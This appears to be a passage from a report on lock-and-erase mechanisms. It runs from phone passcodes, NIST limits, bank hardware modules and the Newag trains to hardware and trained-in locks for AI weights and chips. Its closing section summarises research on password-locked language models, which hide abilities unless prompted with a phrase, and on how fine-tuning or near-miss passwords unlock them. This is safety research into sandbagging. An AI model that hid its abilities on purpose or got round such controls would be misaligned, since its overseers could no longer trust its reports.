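The US government has not published how often its weapons locked after wrong codes, but failures of civilian devices with similar features are publicly known. Phones limit the number of wrong passcode attempts, some encrypted drives become unreadable after a fixed number of tries, and the sealed devices that store banks' cryptographic keys erase them if someone tampers with the device. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, so it shows how a lock can fail its owner but not how often this happens.

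### Phones that delay and then erase

An iPhone encrypts its data with keys that depend on both the owner's passcode and a secret number built into the phone. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* explains that a thief therefore has to guess the passcode on the phone itself rather than on a faster machine. Each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, so a thief could try every four-digit passcode in about 13 minutes and every six-digit one in about 22 hours. To slow guessing further, the phone also makes people wait after repeated mistakes.

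| Wrong passcodes so far | Wait before the next try |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | None |
| 4 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 15 minutes |
| 7 | 1 hour |
| 8 | 3 hours |
| 9 | 8 hours |
| 10 | No more tries until the owner connects the phone to a computer |

If the owner has turned on Erase Data, the tenth wrong passcode wipes the phone. Restarting the phone restarts the current wait before the next attempt.

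John Gruber, who writes a technology blog, never turned on the option to erase his iPhone after ten wrong passcodes, because he feared a friend might enter them as a prank. When he asked about the option on Twitter, more than 4,000 people answered, and two-thirds of them also left it off. The prank would have taken about two and a half hours on older iPhones, based on the waits after wrong passcodes that ElcomSoft, which makes software for extracting data from phones, measured in *The Evolution of iOS Passcode Security*. On a current iPhone it would take more than twelve hours. A saboteur could use up the tries on a five-try lock without delays in less than a minute, so delays protect the owner against deliberate erasure as well as against guessing.

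Apple also doesn't count consecutive repeats of the same wrong passcode. This protects an owner who keeps entering an old passcode, and it doesn't weaken security because a thief gains nothing by repeating a failed guess. Under the same rule, the crew with the misprinted code sheet in the earlier example would use up one try instead of five. No public document shows whether any PAL works this way.

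### Limits in the NIST guidelines

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for US federal agencies. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts when a central server checks the password or code. After that, the server must disable the password or code, and the user must register a new one or link the old one to the account again.

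NIST chose a limit of 100 tries to balance the chance of a correct guess against the work of recovering accounts. Someone with 100 tries at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Agencies may allow fewer tries.

The cap is 10 when a device checks a short code itself, such as the PIN on a security key. After 10 wrong entries, the device stops working for logins and the user needs a different one. Ten tries give a thief a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN, or 1 in 1,000 for a four-digit PIN, the shortest that NIST allows. A lower cap makes sense because the thief has the device and no server is monitoring for suspicious behavior.

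These odds assume random codes. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a web version of the guidelines, requires agencies to reject common passwords. The list of rejected passwords should be long enough that an attacker is likely to reach the limit on attempts before guessing a password that isn't on it.

NIST treats delays as an addition to the cap. They are optional for passwords, where the wait might grow from 30 seconds to an hour as an account approaches its limit. Fingerprint and face systems must use them. After five failures, or ten if the system can detect fakes, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, the system must stop accepting fingerprints or faces and offer another method if the user has one. Rightful users need this many tries because even a reader that meets NIST's target may reject its owner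 up to one time in twenty.

### Locking out someone else on purpose

Anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords over the internet. Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts that lock after five failures. An attacker who sends 100 wrong passwords a second could lock every account in less than nine minutes. With a limit of 100 failures, the attack would still take less than three hours.

In October 2020 an anonymous user raised this problem with ARIN, the organization that assigns internet addresses in North America. ARIN's *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020) records the user's request that ARIN stop locking accounts after five failures and use a limit closer to 100, along with longer waits or a test to filter out automated attempts. The request describes a risk and does not report an actual attack.

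NIST's rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, allow organizations to lock an account for a set time, lock it until an administrator releases it, or only delay the next attempt. NIST notes that most automatic lockouts are temporary because attackers could otherwise use them to deny service.

An attacker can abuse delays too. If a one-hour wait applies to everyone who tries an account, an attacker can keep the owner out by entering one wrong password as each wait ends. After about four days, the account would reach NIST's cap of 100 failed attempts and lock completely.

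A server can avoid this by counting failures separately for each device or internet address, so that a stranger's mistakes don't block the owner's usual laptop. But an attacker who controls 1,000 addresses and gets five tries from each has 5,000 guesses, enough for a 1 in 200 chance of finding a random six-digit code. Capping failures across the whole account would prevent that, but it would also let the attacker lock the owner out again.

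*AC-7 Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* reproduces a NIST control that lets users who have run out of password attempts log in by another method, which has its own limit. If that method requires a physical security key, an attacker who knows only the username can't use up those attempts to lock the user out. However, the organization then has to protect a second login method, and users may lose their keys.

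### Sealed devices that erase their keys

A hardware security module is a sealed device that stores secret keys and uses them without releasing them. For example, a bank's computer can send it a payment message and get back a signed copy. The main US standard for such devices is FIPS 140-3, which NIST divides into four levels of increasing security. The security-testing company atsec (2019) lists the physical requirements for each level.

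| Level | Physical protection | Required response to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None |
| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | None; an inspector has to notice the damage |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, with sensors on covers and doors | The device erases its keys if someone opens it |
| 4 | Sensors all around the device, and protection against deliberately induced faults | The device erases its keys if someone breaks in from any side |

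Levels 3 and 4 resemble active protection in nuclear weapons, except that the device erases information and doesn't have to damage its parts.

Heat, cold and abnormal voltage can also make a chip malfunction in ways that help an attacker. A Level 4 device must therefore shut down or erase its keys when it detects these conditions, while a Level 3 device can instead pass tests showing that they don't expose its secrets. A broken cooling system can also trigger the shutdown or erasure, denying legitimate users access.

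The chip maker AMD sells a system that monitors for tampering, for example through a port that engineers use for testing, and can erase a key in battery-backed memory. This memory loses its contents without power, which makes the key easy to erase, but a dead battery during a power cut would also destroy it. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, the company leaves enclosures and coatings to whoever builds the finished product, so a buyer can't judge the product by its chip alone.

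NIST calls its security levels "qualitative". A buyer can learn from a certificate which protections a laboratory checked, but not how much time or money it would take to defeat them. Independent tests sometimes measure this. Fabio (2024) reported in *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* that a researcher recovered a Windows laptop's disk encryption key in 43 seconds with less than $10 of hardware. Microsoft had claimed that bypassing the encryption required skill and lengthy access to the machine. The laptop had no tamper response, so the result doesn't apply to Level 3 or 4 modules, but it is a reason to distrust a maker's own estimate.

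A software flaw can make a sealed device insecure even if nobody opens it. Coldcard wallets are small devices that hold the keys to their owners' bitcoin. By August 2026 thieves had taken about $88 million from Coldcard users because of a flaw introduced in the device's software in 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin's $88M ColdCard Hack Isn't Over* (2026). Analysts warned that thieves would eventually empty every vulnerable wallet and urged owners to move their money. The thieves apparently didn't need the devices, so a stronger casing or a stricter limit on tries probably wouldn't have stopped them.

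### A drive with two tries left

The IronKey is a USB drive that encrypts everything on it and makes the contents permanently unreadable after ten wrong passwords. Stefan Thomas, a programmer in San Francisco, used one to store the keys to 7,002 bitcoin, then lost the paper with the password. By January 2021 he had used eight of the ten guesses, and the bitcoin was worth about $220 million, according to a New York Times report quoted by Gruber (2021). TechRadar's *IronKey maker couldn't liberate this locked $260m Bitcoin wallet* reported that Kingston, the manufacturer, had confirmed it couldn't unlock the drive either.

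The lock worked as designed, applying the same limit to a forgetful owner as to a thief. It has kept Thomas from the money even though he hasn't reached the limit, because his last two guesses are too valuable to risk. If he could narrow the password to 1,000 equally likely candidates, two guesses would give him a 1 in 500 chance of opening the drive. Without a limit, he could type all 1,000 within a few hours.

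The drive may be less secure than its manufacturer's answer suggests. Unciphered's *Project* describes about a year of work on the problem by the company, which recovers lost cryptocurrency. In October 2023 Unciphered wrote Thomas an open letter offering to help and claimed to have recovered data from a similar IronKey, according to Blockworks' *Crypto security firm offers to recover ex-Ripple CTO's bitcoin fortune*. The company has an interest in advertising its skill, and it had not opened Thomas's own drive. But if the claim is right, the ten-try limit protects only secrets worth less to a thief than about a year of specialist work, which $220 million would easily justify.

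Thomas also hired other specialists, but the drive was still locked in July 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Stefan Thomas Faces Final Password Attempts for $777 Million Bitcoin Fortune* (2026), a summary of news reports.

### Farm machinery taken from Ukraine

In spring 2022, Russian troops in the occupied city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. Some of the machines went more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found they couldn't start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* attributes much of this account to one unnamed contact in Melitopol.

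It is unclear who locked the machines. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits the dealer, while The Drive notes that the reports did not identify anyone. The German broadcaster DW reports that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, some of whose machines were also stolen, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that they had been locked remotely.

Remotely locking the harvesters was the civilian equivalent of command disablement, but it was probably much easier to undo. A disabled nuclear weapon needs a major rebuild, whereas whoever locked a harvester could presumably unlock it with another command, so a false alarm would do little harm. But sending the lock command required a working connection to the machine in a war zone.

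The lock also didn't get the machines back. The thieves could still sell them for parts, and the contact had heard that they had found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock. Some experts thought this was possible, and DW notes that American farmers had already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to avoid its restrictions on repairs. The reports appeared within days of the story breaking, so they are evidence that the lock stopped the thieves at first, but not that it kept working.

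Farmers who buy such machines depend on the people who can lock them. DW reports a concern that a machine could be disabled for any reason. John Deere was already facing lawsuits over its control of repairs at the time.

### Polish trains that would not start

The Polish manufacturer Newag built Impuls trains for the regional railway in Lower Silesia. An independent workshop, SPS, won the contract to maintain eleven of them, and in 2022 some of the trains it had serviced would not start. When SPS tried to tow one of them away with a working train, that train stopped too, according to the rail news site RAILTARGET.

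With more than half the trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag attributed the problem to a "safety system", but its 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS incurred a penalty of more than 2 million złoty (roughly $500,000), according to Rollingstock World.

SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers, who got the trains running after two months of analysis, and service resumed that August. Railway Supply reported that the group announced in December 2023 that Newag had deliberately programmed the failures. The alleged triggers included maintenance by an outside workshop, a million kilometers of travel and, for several trains, a particular date in November 2022. Janusz Cieszyński, a former Polish digital minister, supported the findings, and the antitrust and law enforcement authorities began to investigate.

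Newag denies the accusation. Newag (2025) argued that it had no reason to cause faults, because maintenance brings in only about 5% of its business and its sales depend on a reputation for reliability. Even if Newag had no motive, what Dragon Sector found in the software would still need explaining. By July 2024, Newag was suing SPS and the hackers for €1.37 million for defamation and copyright infringement, and SPS was preparing a counterclaim (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*).

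Dragon Sector said that nobody can update the trains' software remotely, according to Railway Technology, though some accounts assumed that Newag had stopped the trains remotely. If the group's other claims are right, the locks were already in the software and needed no signal from the manufacturer. Pakistani officials had feared a hidden switch of this kind in American locks. The railway had the trains, the manuals and a maintenance contractor, yet it took outside specialists two months to find the cause. Until then, only Newag could get the trains moving, and it charged extra to repair the ones the railway sent back.

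### Delays, backups and quorums

A lock that only delays further tries never shuts the owner out for good, but it lets a patient thief keep guessing. With eight hours between tries, trying every four-digit code would take about nine years, and every six-digit code about 900. Delays are therefore enough when the code is long or the secret soon loses its value, but a short code that protects a lasting secret also needs a limit on the number of tries.

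Apple's Macs combine delays with separate counters for failed attempts. The owner gets ten password attempts at the login window, ten more in recovery mode, and ten for each of up to three recovery methods. The data become unrecoverable once all of these attempts, up to 50 in total, have failed. If the recovery keys are long and random, the extra attempts allowed for them hardly help a thief. But the owner has to keep those keys safe, because anyone who finds one needs only one try.

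Apple also lifts the limits once the owner has logged in, and restores them after a restart. If the limits stayed in place after login, malicious software could deliberately enter wrong passwords until the data were lost. However, lifting them lets software on a logged-in Mac make unlimited guesses at the password.

A backup key is the most direct remedy for erasure and lockout. Companies can store recovery keys for employees' computers in a central system, so that an employee who forgets a password is delayed by an hour instead of losing the data. But the central system has to be as secure as the computers, because someone who breaks into it could unlock all of them without being slowed by the limit on password attempts.

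A company can protect the backup of the key with secret sharing, for example by giving shares to five employees and requiring any three of them to recover it. This makes recovery slower in an emergency, because three people have to be available, and three dishonest employees could steal the key.

The company can reduce the second risk by giving the quorum only the power to reset the counter on a locked device. Three dishonest employees would then get more guesses, but not the key. A reset can't restore an erased key, so a device that erases its keys still needs a backup.

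Backups also tend to disappear while nobody needs them, as Thomas's piece of paper did. If each of the five employees has a 5% chance of losing their share in any year, independently of the others, the chance that fewer than three shares remain is about 0.1% after one year and about 8% after five years without a check. The company can keep the risk near 0.1% a year by testing the shares annually and issuing a new set whenever one is missing.

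## Designs for locking AI model weights in hardware

Encrypted model weights are useless without their key, just as an early US nuclear bomb was useless without its capsule of fissile material. But a machine must decrypt the weights to run the model, and a thief who can read that machine's memory can then copy them. Hardware designs therefore try to control which machines decrypt the weights and what happens when someone breaks into one.

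### Releasing a key to approved machines

Large models run on accelerators, chips that do huge amounts of arithmetic at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the main supplier. Some support confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps part of the memory unreadable to the rest of the machine and to the people who run it. An owner could use this to gate weights as follows:

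1. The owner encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key. The encrypted files can go on any disk, while the key goes to a key service on separate machines.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the software as it loads. Changing one character of the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The server asks for the key, and the key service replies with a random number it has never used before.
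4. The security hardware signs a statement containing that number, the fingerprint and a new public key. It signs with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the owner has approved software with that fingerprint, and that the random number is the one it just sent.
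6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the server's new public key and sends it.
7. The server decrypts the key, and then the weights, inside the protected memory.

The random number stops a thief from reusing an attestation recorded earlier, and the new public key means that anyone who intercepts the reply can't read it.

An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If an approved program has a flaw that lets outsiders read its memory, the key service will still release the key to it. The owner can withdraw approval after finding the flaw, but the weights may already have been stolen.

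A large model also needs many chips, and the links between them need encryption too. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, holds 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights takes at least 13. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its own memory about 11%. In the paper's scheme, each chip shares one temporary key with all the chips that receive its data, so an attacker who breaks into one chip can read everything its neighbors send to it.

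In early 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing was an early-access product that worked on only one server at a time. According to the same study, Nvidia did not claim the product could resist sophisticated physical tampering, and researchers sometimes find serious flaws in such systems that attackers can exploit without physical access to the machine.

A failure of the key service can also lock the owner out of the model. Servers that are already running hold the key and keep working, but a server that restarts must request the key again. If 3,000 servers each restart about once a month, a one-day failure would keep about 100 of them offline. A failure just after a power cut that shut down every server would keep all 3,000 offline.

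### One stolen server and one backup

Suppose a company runs its model on one server in a rented building and keeps a backup elsewhere, with the encrypted weights in one place and a copy of the key in another. The server costs $400,000, and training the model cost $500 million.

| What happens | What the thief has | What the company has |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves take the server, and it erases its key in time | Unreadable files | The model, once a new server is running |
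| Thieves copy the decrypted weights before the erasure | A working model | The model, once a new server is running |
| A false alarm erases the key | Nothing | The model, after a delay |
| A false alarm erases the key, and the backup key is missing | Nothing | Unreadable files |

If the erasure works, the company loses $400,000 and some time in the theft. In a false alarm it loses only the time, unless someone has lost the backup key, in which case the false alarm costs $500 million.

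Weights can be restored from a backup, but a warhead with ruined parts stays out of service until the plant rebuilds it, even if complete drawings and an identical warhead are available. An owner of weights can therefore use a much more sensitive alarm than the military can, provided that someone regularly checks that the backup works.

However, a failed erasure is worse than a failed bomb lock. In the earlier example, a thief with ten stolen bombs had about a 40% chance of getting one that works. A thief with ten stolen servers and equally reliable protection to defeat would have the same chance of getting the model, but could then run it on any number of machines. Giving each bomb its own code limits the loss, but giving each server its own key would not, because every key decrypts the same weights. Changing the key would not help either once someone had decrypted a copy.

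A stolen copy of the weights would still contain any lock trained into them, but locks in the owner's hardware would no longer protect it. The thief still needs suitable chips to run the model, which is one argument for locking chips as well.

### Chips that stop without a fresh licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, proposed a security module for every high-performance data-center chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware (the low-level code that controls the chip) and, where required, a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. Many chips already had parts of this system, but those parts could not withstand an owner determined to defeat them. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build a system that could.

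*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described a simpler design that might have worked on existing chips. Firmware would disable a chip unless it had an unused licence from a regulator. According to the paper, this was possible within a year on chips with three common security features, which the H100 appeared to have.

RAND, another research institute, pointed out that the H100 already counts its arithmetic operations and memory traffic, so a licence could cap those counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible to firmware.

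The most thorough design puts the lock throughout the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small security blocks, each controlling some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as routing data left or right. Each block works the same way:

1. Its allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use.
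3. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the work.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Livermore's self-disabling weapon of the 1960s had a similar aim.

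Petrie chose a switch that turns the chip off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room. The drawback is that the chip always depends on the authorizer. A PAL needs a code once, shortly before use, whereas these blocks need new licences for as long as the chip runs. In Petrie's example, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need two licences per block per day, so the authorizer has to sign about 23,000 licences every second.

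To protect users from a broken connection, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. But longer licences don't help a chip that loses power, because its allowance goes back to zero. After a major blackout, every chip would need new licences at a time when the network might also be down.

### If someone could forge a licence

Petrie's main design relies on ECDSA, a widely used digital signature method. Anyone who could forge its signatures could license every chip that accepts them. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer might make that possible. So might a mathematical discovery, if it led to a method that works in practice on keys of the length in use. A theoretical result showing that some class of problems is easier than experts thought would not be enough on its own.

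The AES-256 encryption that would protect the weights is less vulnerable to quantum computers. The best known general quantum attack would make its 256-bit key about as hard to find as a 128-bit key is for ordinary computers, which is still infeasible. But the key service delivers that key with public-key encryption, in the sixth step above. Someone who recorded the message could read it years later if that encryption were broken, and then decrypt any copy of the encrypted files they had kept. Owners therefore have reason to use quantum-resistant methods for key delivery now. The signatures only need to stay unforgeable for as long as the chips are worth controlling.

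A broken signature method would be hard to replace because Petrie's chips have the authorizer's public key built permanently into their circuits. The paper recommends mixing several kinds of block in one chip, including some that use AES-256 and some that use no cryptography.

A block without cryptography would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authorizer also knows, and each licence would have to supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 monthly or emergency licences, a thief who had recorded them all might know half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the rest would then take about a year at one try a second. That looks too long for this worst case, because some requests would be mostly for bits the thief already knows. Including those requests, each try has a 0.75⁵⁰ chance of success, or about 1 in 1.8 million, so the thief would unlock one block in about three weeks on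 average. A longer delay between tries would be a simple remedy.

### Enclosures that erase keys or ruin chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system called flexHEG. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", a second chip that monitors all data going in and out. The guarantee processor could encrypt a model before it left the enclosure so that only approved devices could decrypt it. A company could then place its model in another country without giving anyone there the weights.

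Tampering with the enclosure would erase all its secrets. Owners could also choose to have tampering blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The tamper system would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

Whether the enclosure should erase the keys or destroy the chip depends on what it protects. Erasing the keys is enough to keep a thief from reading the weights. If the aim is to keep the thief from using the chip, erasure is not enough, because the thief might remove the chip's restrictions and run other models on it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists several ways to ruin a chip, from a voltage surge to a reactive material that would burn its surface.

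Sealing AI chips is harder than sealing the small security modules that banks use. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to release that heat while keeping tools out. Chips also fail, and if each of the 72 chips in a sealed rack has a 1% chance of failing in a year, there is about a 52% chance that at least one will. The operator then has to open the enclosure or do without the chip, so the study suggests including spares.

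When the study appeared, only four devices on sale had the top rating under the US standard for sealed cryptographic modules, and it judged that governments could probably defeat even the best enclosures. Ansari argues for a more modest goal, that an attacker might get in but could not hide the break-in from inspectors, as with the seals that international inspectors put on nuclear material. This would work for an agreement about how countries use their chips, but it would protect weights poorly because a thief could copy them long before the next inspection.

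### How far the work has gone

| Design | What it would control | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Which machines can decrypt the weights | An Nvidia product, with early-access limits in early 2025 |
| Licences in firmware | Whether a chip runs | A proposal for existing chips |
| FlexHEG | Where a model runs and under what rules | Some parts exist; one prototype measures a chip's power use |
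| Embedded off-switches | Whether a chip runs | A design on paper |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Nothing; it reports where chips are and checks their identity | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs |

Ansari places hardware enforcement among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms in the review. Once firms have developed it, getting the chips into wide enough use might take another four years. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) also describes enforcement as mostly policy proposals rather than circuits that engineers could build. The paper proposes chips that slow AI work down when necessary, because a complete shutdown would disrupt everything else on the system.

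### What one false trigger would stop

The damage from a mistake depends mainly on how many chips share the part that fails. The table assumes each chip uses 1,200 watts and rents for $3 an hour, which is an invented price.

| What goes wrong | Chips stopped | Their power use | Rent lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad sensor in one sealed rack | 72 | 0.09 megawatts | $5,200 |
| The loss of a signing key for one batch of chips | 100,000 | 120 megawatts | $7.2 million |
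| The loss of a signing key for all chips | 1 million | 1,200 megawatts | $72 million |

If chips have public keys built into their circuits, losing the only copy of the matching signing key would permanently disable them. Replacing a million chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places and using a different key for each batch of chips. Backups give thieves more copies to steal. A thief with the key could license chips without limit but couldn't turn off anyone else's. Petrie would guard against theft by requiring a quorum to use the key.

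A failure of the licensing service would be less severe at first. Suppose a million chips hold seven-day licences and renew them every day, and 1% of the chips restart each day and need a new licence. If the service fails, about 10,000 chips are down after one day and about 59,000 after six. The rest stop during the seventh day. The operators therefore have most of a week to fix the fault, compared with only hours if licences lasted a single day.

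FlexHEG has a similar weak point, since a device might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working, and a faulty update could disable devices that were otherwise fine. If all devices updated at once, the fault would reach every one of them. If a million devices instead updated at random times over the three months, about 11,000 would receive the bad update on its first day, and the maker could withdraw it before it reached the rest.

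The lost rent does not include harm to people who depend on the chips. Shutting down a whole data center also stops unrelated work, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of buildings that might need an emergency AI shutdown. CNAS would put its controls mainly on data-center chips, so a hospital scanner with its own GPU would keep working. But a hospital that sent its scans to a model in an affected data center would lose that service.

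### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly defended its chips after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Its post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denied that the chips had any such features and argued that they never should. Nvidia said a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

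In the post, Nvidia also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government project that offered strong encryption but let the government read the messages. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and its existence made people trust the technology less. Nvidia rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because remote wiping is an optional feature that the owner controls.

Nvidia was arguing against controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", which is not what CNAS and the flexHEG paper propose. CNAS wrote that licences need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors, and the flexHEG design would be fully open to inspection. But a buyer who knows about a licence still can't run the chip if a regulator refuses to renew it, so the parking-brake comparison fits. Petrie's own list of risks includes the deletion of every signing key, the kind of single point of failure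 that Nvidia warned about.

The objection is much weaker against gating weights, because the model's owner can run the key service and keep the backup, so nobody else has to hold a switch. For chips, Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse", and suggest that several major governments should have to approve any rule. They also describe arrangements that would give a foreign government permanent private use of a model on its own devices. This would address the fear Pakistani officials had about American locks, but the model's owner could no longer withdraw access if the foreign government misused the model.

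### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The bill concerns tracking chips rather than disabling them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips.

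In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

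That month a spy scandal increased support in Congress for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the location and identity of chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It did not give a start date.

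On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his approval as the last one needed to add them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also supported the bills and wanted every exported chip "tagged". At a hearing the same day, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. As of December 4 the defense bill had not become law.

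China opposes the legislation. In July, after reports that the Senate would add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defense bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. It also warned of damage to global supply chains, but did not repeat the accusation about backdoors (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

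To estimate a chip's location, a trusted computer can send it a random number and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means that the chip is less than about 93 miles away. Network delays make the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Beijing, but it can't always distinguish a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. Tracking also leaves a smuggled chip running until someone retrieves it or cuts its power.

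## Experiments with locks trained into the model itself

A key service can't affect a copy of the weights that someone has already decrypted. Some developers also publish their weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them on their own computers. A developer who wants to restrict part of such a model needs a lock that travels with the file, as a PAL travels with its warhead.

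*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that users can trivially disable content filters and other safeguards outside the model. Developers therefore have to train the lock into the model's weights.

The main threat to such a lock is fine-tuning, further training on a small set of examples. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's answers closer to those in the examples. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training, and businesses use it to adapt models to their own work. It can also remove restrictions, sometimes by accident. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

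### A password in the prompt

A password-locked model shows an ability only when the user's prompt contains a set phrase. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models from language models with about 7 billion weights. They trained each one to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained the password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

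The researchers wanted to know whether a developer who suspects that a model has a hidden ability could bring it out by fine-tuning, without the password. They weren't trying to build a secure lock. Fine-tuning usually worked. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good examples and could only mark the model's own answers right or wrong, they still recovered most of the programming ability. They did worse in mathematics, because the locked model gave too few right answers to reward.

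They also tried a different password for each subject, like the separate codes for northern and southern bombs in the earlier example. Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked the others too. Using several passwords also made the lock worse, since the model did better without the right password and worse with it.

Locks were somewhat stronger when they were part of training from the start. Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock these models, but the models had only 18 million weights and did a toy task.

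A trained password is also less exact than a code. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports tests in which near-misses and some wrong passwords also opened the lock. A PAL should reject a code with one wrong digit just as it would a random code. If thousands of phrases are close enough to a trained password to open its lock, guessing one that works is thousands of times easier than the designer intended.

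### A key that rearranges the weights

The closest match to a coded lock comes from El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. Their key acts on the weights instead of the prompt:

1. The developer chooses about 5% of the weights and a secret list of swaps among them. The list is the key.
2. During the original training, the developer trains the model on public text in both its normal and its swapped arrangement. Only the swapped arrangement changes the chosen 5%, so the normal model comes to depend on the other weights.
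3. The developer trains the swapped model on restricted material, changing only the 5%. A penalty keeps the normal model's behavior the same.
4. The developer publishes the weights in their normal order. Anyone with the key can make the swaps and use the restricted ability.

The researchers built models with 180 million and 650 million weights. The larger one learned Spanish in its swapped arrangement without getting any better at Spanish in its normal one. The smaller one memorized 400 invented biographies but could recall none of them without the key.

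They then simulated an attacker who had the weights and half of the biographies. After 100 rounds of fine-tuning on that half, the model still couldn't recall any of the others. An attacker with up to 90% of the key recovered almost nothing. The lock increased the computing needed for training by about 5%, and the public model needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one. In another test, three keys opened three levels of access, each higher level including those below it.

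The biography test is good evidence that secret records don't leak, because nobody can work out one invented person's salary from another's. It is weaker evidence that skills stay locked, because someone can train the public model to speak Spanish using Spanish text, which is easy to find. At best, the lock makes this as hard as teaching Spanish to a model that never learned it. El Feghali and colleagues also tested only three kinds of attack and offer no cryptographic proof.

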